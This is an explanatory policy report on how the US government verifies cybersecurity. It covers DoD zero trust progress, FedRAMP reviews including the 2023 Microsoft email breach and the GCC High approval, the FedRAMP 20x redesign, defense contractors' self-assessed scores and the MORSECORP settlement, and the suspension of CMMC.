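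The zero trust office also wrote the list of activities, sponsored the tests and was responsible for the program's success, roles that an independent examiner would normally keep apart. The Army testers and Mitre came from outside the Navy, which is better than having PEO Digital grade itself. But there is no public sign that an outside body chose the system, set the rules or decided what to publish. DoD recognized the value of independence in its 2022 roadmap, which said that a private government cloud's claim to the advanced level "needs to be independently validated".

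Test results also go out of date. Administrators add accounts and change settings, and Microsoft keeps updating its software. MeriTalk reported that in 2025 a senior Navy technology official was still citing the spring 2024 total of 151 of 152 activities. Attackers' tools have also changed. In November 2026 Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, head of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's shared networks, called AI an "accelerant poured onto everything for which we are responsible" (Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). A system that withstood the attacks of spring 2024 might fail against current ones.

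### Progress toward the 2027 deadline

There appears to be no public count of how many components have reached the target level. The available audits mostly examined plans. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) sampled 11 of the 45 component plans and found that seven had everything the law required. The National Guard Bureau submitted its plan 107 days late and left out most of the required elements, because officials thought the Army and Air Force plans would cover its systems. The Defense Legal Services Agency had submitted nothing because it was waiting for information from DISA. The Defense Media Activity, which runs the military's news and broadcasting, lacked complete information about its own equipment.

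GAO's *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found a similar gap among the department's business systems. Four of the 24 programs it reviewed had no plan for reaching zero trust by the deadline.

Many components are relying on Thunderdome, a shared set of zero trust tools that DISA is building. The inspector general reported that Thunderdome covered 85 of the 91 target activities by January 2025, and DISA expected it to be fully operational by fiscal year 2027. The 85 measures what the product can do. A component still has to install it, configure it properly and find another way to complete the remaining six activities.

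In November 2026, less than 11 months before the deadline, DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity system. The agency called such a system "the critical first layer" of its zero trust design, according to Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*. Some components already have working identity systems, as Flank Speed does, but the search makes it hard to believe that every component will finish on time. Stanton also warned that giving a military command a complex zero trust network without training people to run it would not work. The 91 out of 91 scores would not reveal whether a command with the right equipment also had people trained to run it.

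The department is further behind on systems outside ordinary office computing. Congress had told it to write zero trust policies for weapons, infrastructure and operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes such as heating and water treatment, but these were unfinished as of November 2024. The zero trust office told the inspector general that constantly verifying a weapon's systems could delay its firing and cause a mission to fail. The department then promised policies for operational technology by December 2025 and for infrastructure and weapons by December 2026. Early that December, the Defense Logistics Agency's research director said a pilot project for heating and cooling systems was going well (Federal News Network's *DLA bringing power of R&D to zero trust challenges* (2026)).

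A new version of the strategy, meant to cover these systems, has also been delayed. In September 2025 Resnick expected it by that December or January 2026, according to MeriTalk. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) reported that by December 2025 he was estimating March 2026. It had apparently not appeared by early December 2026, and the 2027 deadline for the original target level remained in place.

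In late November 2026, Stone and Satter (2026) reported in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* that a real break-in could expose tactical, personnel and logistics data. Parts of the story were still unconfirmed a few days later, according to *US Air Force Cloud One Hacked* (Abdullahi, 2026). A break-in alone doesn't show that zero trust failed, since the strategy tells components to expect one. To judge the defenses, outsiders would need to know how far the hackers got and how quickly the Air Force noticed. The Navy's announcement about Flank Speed left out the same two kinds of information.

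## FedRAMP and the security authorization of cloud services

Much of the federal government's data sits on computers that belong to cloud companies. Since 2011 the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has let agencies share one security review of each cloud service rather than each starting from scratch. The program has been better at sharing paperwork than at guaranteeing security. In 2023 Chinese hackers stole officials' email from a Microsoft service that FedRAMP had authorized, and in 2024 FedRAMP approved another Microsoft service even though its reviewers weren't confident they could assess it. A redesign called FedRAMP 20x appears to be speeding up approvals, but there is little public evidence on whether it makes the services safer.

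### How a service gets approved

OMB created FedRAMP while the Obama administration was pushing agencies to move to the cloud. Until then, each agency vetted cloud services itself and sometimes interpreted the federal requirements in its own way, as ProPublica explained in a 2026 investigation. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the program under the motto "do once, use many times". OMB told agencies to use FedRAMP for all their cloud services by June 2014, except private clouds inside federal buildings.

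The requirements depend on how much harm a failure could do. At the low impact level, losing the data or the service would have limited effects on an agency. At the moderate level the effects would be serious, such as a large financial loss, and at the high level they could be catastrophic, as with some police and health systems. Each level has its own baseline of controls from NIST's catalog. Under FedRAMP's 2015 framework, 97 core controls needed retesting at least once a year. In April 2023 about 76 percent of the large agencies' authorizations were for moderate services and 17 percent for high ones, according to GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024).

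Suppose a company sells scheduling software that the Labor Department wants to use. The company needs an agency to sponsor it, and Labor agrees. The company writes a system security plan that describes its controls. It then hires an accredited outside assessor, as many defense contractors were to do under CMMC, to test the controls and report the results. The company lists the weaknesses in a plan of action. These documents, along with the assessor's test plan, make up the authorization package. Labor reviews the package and, if it accepts the remaining risk, issues an "authority to operate". FedRAMP's office checks the assessor's documents before listing the service as authorized.

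Providers could also apply to a joint board of technology chiefs from the Defense Department, Homeland Security and GSA. Agency officials told GAO that the board took longer but seemed to review packages in more detail. In December 2022, Congress passed a law to replace the board.

Once the scheduling software has its authorization, the Treasury can read the same package and issue its own. This reuse is the main purpose of the program, and it has grown quickly. The 24 largest agencies held 390 authorizations in June 2017 and 1,478 in April 2023, or about five for each of the 300 services authorized at that time.

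Reusing an authorization also spreads any mistake in the first review. A later agency can catch a mistake only if it reads the security package closely, and in 2019 agencies complained that they got access for 30 days at a time and couldn't freely download the files. They could renew access by email, but it was easier to trust the sponsoring agency's review.

### Costs, and agencies that went around the program

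The cost of an authorization is hard to determine. Eight of the 13 providers GAO asked gave estimates, which ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, but they didn't all count the same things. One reported about $367,000 for its assessor alone. A small business reported $3 million for its staff, contractors, assessor and the infrastructure changes needed to meet the requirements. The $3 million figure is probably the better guide for a newcomer with an unprepared system.

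The agencies' cost estimates were also hard to compare. Five of the six agencies that GAO asked gave figures, covering 59 authorizations. Veterans Affairs estimated about $380,000 for each service it sponsored, and the Small Business Administration about $18,000. OMB wanted FedRAMP to reduce costs but hadn't told agencies which costs to track, so it had no good way to tell whether it did.

Many agencies used services that had never been through the process. In a survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of the 24 largest agencies said they used cloud services without a FedRAMP authorization. One agency used 90 of them, and the other 14 used 157 in total. GAO also surveyed 83 providers. Of the 47 that replied, 31 said agencies had used their unauthorized services in fiscal year 2017.

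Some officials told GAO that no authorized service met their needs. Another official said that providers wouldn't pursue compliance without enough federal customers to make it worthwhile. One agency issued its own authorization in the meantime because a provider was taking so long to get through FedRAMP.

OMB was not checking whether agencies followed its FedRAMP guidance. More than five years after the deadline for agencies to comply, one of its lawyers told GAO that the office had no mechanism for enforcing the guidance. In late 2022, nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, still reported using unauthorized services, and 14 reported using none. These figures come from agencies' reports to OMB, and GAO noted that OMB had not made sure the reports were complete and accurate, so the apparent improvement since 2019 is uncertain.

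### Checking a service after approval

After a cloud service was approved, FedRAMP required its provider to submit monthly updates, including progress on the plan of action. The agencies that used the service were responsible for reviewing the updates.

In 2019 GAO found that this monitoring depended on copy-protected PDFs, Word documents and spreadsheets. Agencies couldn't easily feed these into their security software, so an employee checking the state of one control had to open the files, confirm they were current and search for it. Members of the joint board's technical staff said an agency might not know when a provider had uploaded an update. FedRAMP's director said agencies could turn on automatic notices, but GAO found that agencies didn't know about the feature. Of 23 agencies, 21 said the monitoring needed improvement.

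The agencies' own paperwork also had gaps. Cloud providers and agencies each have controls to test. A provider might be responsible for encrypting stored files, for example, while the agency decides which employees can open them. GAO examined the packages for ten agency systems that relied on popular cloud services, and only three fully summarized the results of the agency's tests. It is a bad sign that GSA, which runs the program, left out the results for 17 controls on one of its own systems, though GAO's sample was too small to represent the whole government.

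### The 2023 theft of government email

ProPublica reported that Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC) had FedRAMP's approval to hold moderate-impact data. In May and June 2023, hackers with ties to the Chinese government got into mailboxes in GCC and elsewhere on Microsoft's email service. They reached 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an investigation by a panel of government officials and private experts.

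When someone logs in to a Microsoft mailbox, the login system issues a token, a piece of data that identifies the user, and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature before it opens the mailbox. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, which let them forge tokens. That key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software meant that the mail servers also accepted it for government and business accounts. The hackers could therefore open almost any mailbox on the service.

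Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced its consumer keys manually and infrequently until 2021, when a major outage linked to that process led it to stop. It had no automatic alert for active keys that were too old. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. The company had suggested a likely explanation in a September 2023 blog post, soon realized that it had no evidence for it, and took six months to correct the post. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material", but the Board disagreed.

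The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. State had bought a premium license that included a log of access to individual messages, and its staff had written their own alert for suspicious patterns. Customers without the license couldn't see that log. State was still at the lowest tier of OMB's logging mandate when it caught the intruder.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and blamed Microsoft's security culture. Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. But the Board also found a gap in the government's requirements, which did not "consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". A provider could therefore satisfy a diligent assessor and still have weak protection for its most important keys.

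The Board recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine older approvals, especially of widely used services, and set up expert reviews for high-impact situations. It also wanted providers to give customers logs of access to sensitive data at no extra charge. These recommendations are sensible because the checklist had not kept up with attackers' methods. The rest of the checklist may still have been useful despite the theft, since nobody knows how many other break-ins it prevented.

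### The approval of GCC High

FedRAMP was already in a dispute with Microsoft over a different service, GCC High, a version of Office 365 for more sensitive data. Its users include the Justice and Energy departments and military contractors. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of the service in unusual detail from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

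Microsoft hired an assessor, and the Justice Department did its own review. The department authorized GCC High by early 2020 and soon began using it. The package reached FedRAMP that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where it was encrypted. Members of the team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft replied that drawing the diagrams for every part of GCC High was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email. Months later they received a paper on encryption strategy that didn't show where along the data's path encryption happened. One former reviewer said the team never got past Exchange, the email service.

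John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, called the requests a "rock fetching exercise" and said there was no standard for the drawings. His complaint is fair for the early requests, but FedRAMP later gave Microsoft a template showing the level of detail it expected. Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and fixed problems where possible.

The assessors should have settled these questions before FedRAMP saw the package. A former reviewer said that Coalfire, Microsoft's first assessor, and Kratos, its replacement, both told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they couldn't get the information they needed. Kratos "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

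FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such doubts in confidence, because they might be unwilling to put them in reports for the companies that paid them. The private warnings were useful to FedRAMP, but an agency reading only the official report could miss the assessor's real opinion. Agencies generally trusted the assessors, and 22 of 23 called the outside assessments beneficial in GAO's 2019 survey. GSA told ProPublica that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors, and that assessors should state problems in their formal findings.

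In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. The White House had called him about the email theft, and he believed afterward that it would support him in holding Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. By then, his staff had spent 480 hours on GCC High and held 18 technical sessions with the company. Those hours equal about twelve weeks of work for one person, spread over three and a half years, so FedRAMP must have spent most of that time waiting.

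Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. At a meeting that December, Justice's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side. She believes FedRAMP's approach was misguided and dismissed her department's extensive work. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring had "absolutely no connection" with the review.

A new FedRAMP director restarted the process in the summer of 2024. His team finished reviewing only two of the many services in GCC High and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, four years and eight months after receiving the package. The authorization came with conditions and a cover report that warned agencies of unknown risks. Microsoft says that it never received the team's criticism and that it has met the conditions.

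In its summary, the team gave a practical reason for approving the service: refusal would affect agencies already using it. FedRAMP had helped create that problem by listing GCC High as "in process" on its public marketplace and letting agencies adopt it during the review. Each new customer made refusal more disruptive. A deadline for Microsoft's answers, or a limit on new federal users until it gave them, would have made refusal much easier.

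GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide. The approval of GCC High is hard to defend even by that standard, because the reviewers' main complaint was a lack of information. GCC High may still be well protected. ProPublica's evidence is about what Microsoft couldn't or didn't show, and it doesn't include a break-in traced to the missing diagrams.

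### FedRAMP 20x

The people who prepare written packages can also lie in them. Federal prosecutors have accused a former employee of the consulting company Accenture of hiding a cloud product's deficiencies from assessors and telling others to conceal the "true state of the system" during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which prosecutors have not charged, says it brought the matter to the government.

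FedRAMP 20x is a redesign meant to make the program rely less on documents. According to its website, FedRAMP began the redesign in early 2025 under pressure from the head of GSA and the federal chief information officer, and planned to update the rules every year. Providers must now supply more of their evidence as structured data, which software can read and compare.

Much of this evidence concerns key security indicators, which are short statements of security results that a provider should be able to demonstrate. One indicator might be that every employee logs in with a phishing-resistant method. In a traditional package, the company would describe its login policy and an assessor would check some accounts. Under 20x, a script could query the login system every day and report that 4,998 of 5,000 accounts comply. An agency's software could read the report and raise an alert if the number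 fell, so employees would no longer have to hunt through PDFs.

Automated evidence would have helped more with Microsoft's stolen signing key than with its failure at GCC High. A daily check on the age of signing keys could have flagged the 2016 key long before the theft, if someone had written the check and run it on the consumer login system. At GCC High, the reviewers were trying to understand how the whole system fit together. A script can confirm that 200 known connections use encryption and still miss one that isn't on the list. A company can also leave troublesome machines out of the script. Someone independent still has to check what the data covers, and the new rules keep a role for outside assessors.

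FedRAMP published those rules, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, in June 2026. They replace much of its older guidance with a single set of requirements, which FedRAMP also publishes in machine-readable form. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), providers must file quarterly reports and notify the government of significant changes to their systems. Quarterly reports are too infrequent to catch fast-moving problems, so the new system's value will depend on automated checks between reports.

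The rules also replace the impact levels with certification classes. The dates below are from FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026).

| Class | Nearest older label | Date set for opening 20x applications |
|---|---|---|
| A | None; FedRAMP calls it "Pilot" | August 3, 2026 |
| B | Low | August 31, 2026 |
| C | Moderate | August 31, 2026 |
| D | Presumably high | None; FedRAMP planned a pilot first |

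FedRAMP (2026) said in a July update that the classes are meant to let a provider start small and pay for more assurance as agencies become interested. Providers can also seek a "program certification", separate from certification through an agency (FedRAMP's *Changelog*, 2026). This could help companies that can't find a sponsor, a common complaint in GAO's 2024 audit. However, buyers may read too much into a Class A label. GCC High's "in process" listing was free advertising for a service that FedRAMP had not yet approved.

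The new rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027. According to FedRAMP, the older certification, Rev5, closes to new applicants on June 11, 2027, but existing certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. Agencies will therefore be using services with two kinds of evidence for at least another two years.

### Speed and security

The first results suggest that 20x is fast. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* on November 3, 2026, that the AI company Perplexity was the first to be certified in that class under the full process. If applications opened on schedule, FedRAMP took about nine weeks at most, though Perplexity could have been preparing for much longer. Comparing this with GCC High's 56 months would exaggerate the improvement, because GCC High is a huge collection of services, partly built on decades-old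 code, and handles more sensitive data. Its review was also exceptionally contentious.

ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had been approving services in record numbers with roughly two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its smallest in a decade. Former staff and contractors said it had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that the program now has "strengthened oversight and accountability mechanisms". Good automation and careless reviewing would both let a small staff approve more services, so the number of approvals doesn't show which is responsible.

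The evidence about security is much more limited. In GAO's 2019 survey, 11 of the 24 agencies said FedRAMP had made their data more secure, 10 said it had made no difference, one said its data had become less secure because it had lost control and insight after moving to the cloud, and two didn't answer. These are officials' opinions, and they predate both the email theft and 20x.

There appears to be no published comparison of break-ins at services with the new 20x certification, services with the older Rev5 certification and services with neither. Such a comparison would be difficult to do well, because agencies use different services for different data and hackers prefer some targets to others. FedRAMP could more easily publish how long certified providers take to fix known flaws, or how often simulated attacks succeed against them. Structured reports should make repair times easier to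 collect, and if FedRAMP began now, it could compare 20x with Rev5 before the Rev5 certifications start to disappear.

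## Self-attestation by defense contractors and software suppliers

Cloud companies seeking FedRAMP approval had to hire an outside assessor, but most defense contractors have only had to attest to their own security. Since the end of 2017, contractors with controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own networks have had to meet 110 security requirements, and the Defense Department has mostly relied on them to report whether they do. The few published outside checks found serious gaps. In one case, a company reported a score of 104 out of 110, and a consultant later put the true figure at minus 142. OMB also relied on signed statements from companies that sell software to agencies, until it dropped the requirement in January 2026.

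### The contract clause and the written plan

The contractors' duty comes from DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the Department of Defense's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. The current text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires a contractor to provide "adequate security" on any of its own systems that hold CUI. At a minimum, that means meeting the 110 requirements in NIST Special Publication 800-171, which cover areas such as logins, removable media and incident response. The contractor must also report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and include the same clause in subcontracts that involve CUI. If it stores CUI with an outside cloud company, that company's security must be equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline.

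The deadline for meeting all 110 requirements was December 31, 2017. A few months earlier, the department's procurement policy director, Shay Assad, told contracting staff in a memo that companies could document their implementation with a system security plan and plans of action for the requirements they had not yet met. *As Deadline for Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance Looms, DOD Acknowledges Industry Gaps* (2017) describes this as a tacit admission that some contractors would not be ready. A company without multifactor login could therefore meet the deadline by writing down when it expected to have it.

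The department did little to check the plans. According to one of its briefings, *DFARS 252.204-7012, Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, the agency that manages defense contracts would verify that a plan existed but would not assess it against NIST's requirements. Three years later, the department acknowledged in a new rule, the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), that contractors could therefore handle CUI without meeting all 110 requirements and "without establishing enforceable timelines" for fixing the rest.

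### The 2019 audit

In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI). The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) reports the results. Auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 companies with contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17 whose contracts had expired or that had no CUI on their own systems. They added one company where an earlier audit had found weaknesses. At one of these ten companies they reviewed only a security incident, and they found problems with the controls at the other nine.

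| Weakness | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Idle sessions stayed open too long, or users could keep guessing passwords | 8 |
| No enforcement of multifactor login | 7 |
| No enforcement of strong passwords | 7 |
| Slow repair of known flaws | 6 |
| Poor protection of CUI on removable media | 6 |
| No proper reports or reviews of system activity | 3 |
| Access that didn't match users' duties | 3 |

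The audit's summary lists seven companies with gaps in multifactor login, but that count may be too low. The detailed account describes gaps at all nine companies, with two not using it on their networks and seven not using it on every workstation.

A system administrator at one company said multifactor login was a financial hardship for small businesses. Officials at another considered it unnecessary because their building had strong physical security, but that does not stop remote attackers. A third company set it up during the audit, so cost was probably not the main obstacle there.

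The audit's nine companies were not chosen at random, so the results don't show how common these weaknesses were among the other 12,000. The audit's findings about the department are more informative. Contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements, and they didn't always know which contractors had CUI, so it would have been hard to decide which ones to inspect even if the department had wanted to. According to GAO, the department started the CMMC program because of this audit.

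### The 110-point score

While preparing CMMC, the Department of Defense introduced a score for compliance with the 110 requirements. From November 30, 2020, a contractor subject to those requirements needed a score no more than three years old on file to win a contract. Under the department's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), a company starts at 110 and subtracts points for each requirement it hasn't implemented, with the biggest deductions for the most dangerous gaps.

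| Points lost | Number of controls | Likely effect of a gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | An attacker could exploit the network or steal CUI | Failing to limit access to authorized users |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on how much is in place | Multifactor login for only some users |
| 3 | 14 | Serious but confined | Leaving CUI on a mobile device unencrypted |
| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect | Giving an old username to someone new too soon |

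The remaining control is the system security plan, which has no point value because an assessment can't go ahead without it. A company with a plan but none of the other controls would lose 313 points and score minus 203, the lowest possible result.

A parts maker with three 5-point gaps, four 3-point gaps and six 1-point gaps would lose 33 points and score 77 out of a possible 110. It would have implemented 97 of the 110 controls but still be 11 points below the 88 that CMMC later required before a company could leave any gaps for a plan of action. Another company could also score 77 with 33 one-point gaps, and its network would probably be safer, since none of those gaps gives an attacker an easy way in. A contracting officer who saw only the total couldn't tell the two companies apart.

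The score corrected the main fault of the 2017 arrangement, because a plan of action no longer earned credit for a missing control. If a company had rolled out multifactor login to 75 percent of its users, the control generally counted as unmet. The method made an exception for a control with a "temporary deficiency", which counted as implemented if the company had a suitable plan to fix it. This was reasonable when, say, a software update invalidated the certification of an encryption tool. But the department set no standard limit on how long a deficiency could stay temporary, and a company scoring itself was the first to judge whether its deficiency qualified.

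The department officially had "Low" confidence in these self-generated scores. Its own staff could assess a company more reliably by reviewing its plan, and more reliably still by examining evidence and watching demonstrations. In the 2020 rule, the Department of Defense expected to do about 310 of these government assessments a year. An average of 39,204 companies a year were winning contracts containing the clause, although some never handled CUI. Fewer than 1 percent of these companies could expect a government assessment in any given year.

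The department also estimated that a company would need 30 minutes to calculate its score, because it should already know which controls it lacked. A company with poor records could come up with a score in that time but would need far longer to check it. The rule set no passing mark, so a company could honestly report a 40 and remain eligible to bid, though it might reasonably have worried about being compared with a competitor that reported 104.

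### The MORSECORP case

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had Army and Air Force contracts that required all 110 controls. On January 21, 2021, it reported a score of 104, according to Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. Two 3-point gaps would produce a 104, so the company was reporting almost complete compliance. It had no consolidated security plan for its systems, the document on which the assessment depends, until that day.

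In July 2022, an outside consultant told MORSECORP that it had implemented only 22 percent (about 24) of the required cybersecurity controls and that its real score was minus 142. The company left its earlier score of 104 in the government's database for another 11 months.

Its head of security, Kevin Berich, sued the company and its chief executive under the False Claims Act in January 2023. The act penalizes companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money and lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. A successful whistleblower receives between 15 and 30 percent of what the government recovers, according to Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented him. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*, Berich alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply and that the company had won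 contracts worth tens of millions of dollars by making false statements about its security.

The government sent MORSECORP a subpoena in March 2023, and the company corrected its score that June. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which Berich received $851,000. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted to the false score and to using an outside email host for more than four years without ensuring that the host met the FedRAMP moderate standard. The missing controls included some whose absence could lead to "significant exploitation of the network". The department did not report any theft of data.

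Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether MORSECORP had committed fraud. The admissions don't explain where the score of 104 came from. Someone may have lied or filled in the form without looking closely at the network. The 11-month delay in updating the score is harder to excuse, since the company had the consultant's figure the whole time. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first False Claims Act settlement based on a defense contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

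The MORSECORP case gives companies a reason to avoid outside reviews, because MORSECORP's position would have been easier to defend if it had never hired the consultant. The False Claims Act also covers companies that recklessly disregard or deliberately avoid the truth, but recklessness is harder to prove than that managers received a report and ignored it. A short grace period for correcting a score after an outside review would make it safer to request a review.

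### Whether the penalties deter

MORSECORP's settlement was the ninth under a cybersecurity fraud initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021, and the third to focus on NIST's controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The two largest at that point were about $11 million each. In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 in a case that began with a routine government audit, according to Kiteworks' *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026). The government can therefore catch a company without a whistleblower, but it audits so few contractors that most false scores would probably stay hidden unless an insider reported them.

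The risk of reporting a false score may look small to a company. As a rough calculation, suppose one in ten of the 39,204 contractors had a seriously false score. Nine settlements in about three and a half years would give each of them roughly a 1-in-1,500 chance of being caught in a given year. With a penalty the size of MORSECORP's, the expected cost is about $3,000 a year. Both figures are too high, because they treat all nine settlements as cases about contractors' scores. By the department's own estimates, a single CMMC assessment could cost far more than $3,000, not counting the cost of fixing any problems.

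Real companies don't decide this way. An investigation also brings legal fees, lost business and trouble for the executives involved. Whistleblowers file their suits under seal, so nobody outside the government knows how many are pending. A large reward also gives security staff, who are most likely to know the real score, a reason to report it.

The threat of a False Claims Act suit is probably strongest for companies big enough to employ people who could challenge an inaccurate cybersecurity score. At a twenty-person machine shop, the owner may calculate the score alone, and no one else may know enough to challenge it. Small shops are also the least able to afford the missing controls. The Act is therefore a useful backstop, but it can't replace regular checks.

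No published study appears to examine whether scores became more accurate after these settlements. The department doesn't seem to know how much the scores help. In July 2026, more than eight years after the original deadline, it asked contractors whether self-assessments "improve cybersecurity posture in practice" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Confidence and proof in 2026

The department asked that question as it suspended its move to outside assessors, which made self-assessment the main check again. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) notes that the 110 requirements still apply, that the government will continue some of its own assessments, and that companies can still face False Claims Act cases over inaccurate scores.

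Two vendors published surveys of contractors the following month. Kiteworks surveyed 273 organizations in late July and found that 96 percent were confident their score would hold up under review. Of those, 60 percent said their score on file was current. Just 29 percent had both a current score and a FedRAMP-authorized platform for their data.

Kiteworks sells such a platform, and Defense and Munitions' *Kiteworks warns defense contractors of multi-million dollar risks* repeats the company's statement that the product delivers nearly 90 percent of the controls for CMMC Level 2. A contractor that keeps CUI on its own servers may not need a FedRAMP platform, so the 29 percent figure overstates the problem. The 60 percent figure is more worrying, because filing a current score is the easiest part of the process.

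The sample was also unusual. About 64 percent of respondents said they were subject to CMMC's third and strictest level, and 38 percent were in Europe. Only 5 percent had fewer than 250 employees, so the survey is weak evidence about the small businesses that make up most of the defense supply base.

By contrast, the other survey, which Merrill Research conducted for the compliance company CyberSheath, found that contractors' self-reported scores were rising but their confidence in the accuracy of those scores had fallen by 24 percentage points (*New Report Shows Defense Contractors' Self-Reported Cybersecurity Scores Are Rising*, 2026). A year earlier, CyberSheath's *New Study Reveals Only 1% of Defense Contractors Fully Ready* (2025) reported that 69 percent of contractors claimed compliance through self-assessment, while 1 percent said they were fully prepared for CMMC assessments.

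SecurityWeek's *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* describes the findings of the two 2026 surveys as consistent (Kovacs, 2026), but their findings on confidence look closer to opposite, perhaps because the surveys asked different companies different questions. Both vendors benefit when contractors worry about compliance. Neither survey compared the reported scores with outside assessments of the same companies, which is the only way to find out how many more cases like MORSECORP's there are.

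### The software attestation form

OMB extended self-attestation to software suppliers in September 2022 with memo M-22-18. Before using a company's software, an agency had to get a statement that the company followed secure development practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), OMB also told CISA to write a common form for these statements and set up a central place to store them. The White House approved the form in March 2024. The form required less than the contractors' score did, since a supplier only had to state that it followed the selected practices.

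The form was in use for less than two years. On January 23, 2026, OMB director Russell Vought withdrew the mandate in memo M-26-05. According to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), he called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that it kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and did not account for the danger of insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, but each one now decides what to ask of its suppliers.

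Steve Lipner, who leads the software industry group SAFECode, defended the old requirement in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* (Lipner). He wrote that the attestation wasn't especially burdensome and that any company with a mature security program would almost certainly qualify. A single statement was valid for the whole government, and agencies didn't need scarce software experts to write their own requirements. He argued that if every agency now writes its own, suppliers will spend time on custom paperwork that they could have spent securing their software. Morrison Foerster also expects more uncertainty for sellers in *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).

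Lipner is persuasive about the burden, especially since his group represents companies that had to sign. Vought's complaint about hardware is a reason to add a hardware requirement, but it doesn't explain why the software one had to be withdrawn. His criticism that the process is unproven is stronger. If mature companies already qualified, the attestation can't have changed much for them. Any benefit would have come from weaker suppliers that improved their practices before signing, but some may have signed without improving anything. OMB could have had experts inspect a few dozen suppliers to see which was more common. Instead it withdrew the requirement, and the tailored rules agencies may now write are just as unproven.

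## CMMC certification and its suspension in 2026

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to stop relying on contractors' word about their own security. Phase 2, due to start on November 10, 2026, would have required many companies that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) to get a certificate from an outside assessor to win contracts. On July 13 the department suspended that phase, citing high costs and a shortage of assessors. The shortage was real, and the department had done little to plan for it. The argument about cost is weaker, because most of the money seems to go to security controls that contractors with CUI have had to maintain since the end of 2017 and must still maintain despite the suspension.

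### From five levels to three

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. The first version of CMMC, released in 2020, had five levels. GAO reported that contractors objected to its complexity, the number of requirements and especially the cost of independent assessments. GAO also found that the department had no measures of the program's outcomes, such as reduced risk to sensitive information. The department later agreed to develop some.

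In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version with three levels. It dropped the security practices that the department had added to the federal standards and let more companies assess themselves. The department took almost four years to turn this into binding rules, finishing the program's main rule in October 2024 and the rule that put it into contracts in September 2025. The main rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024), bars contracting officers from awarding or extending a contract unless the company has a current passing result at the required level.

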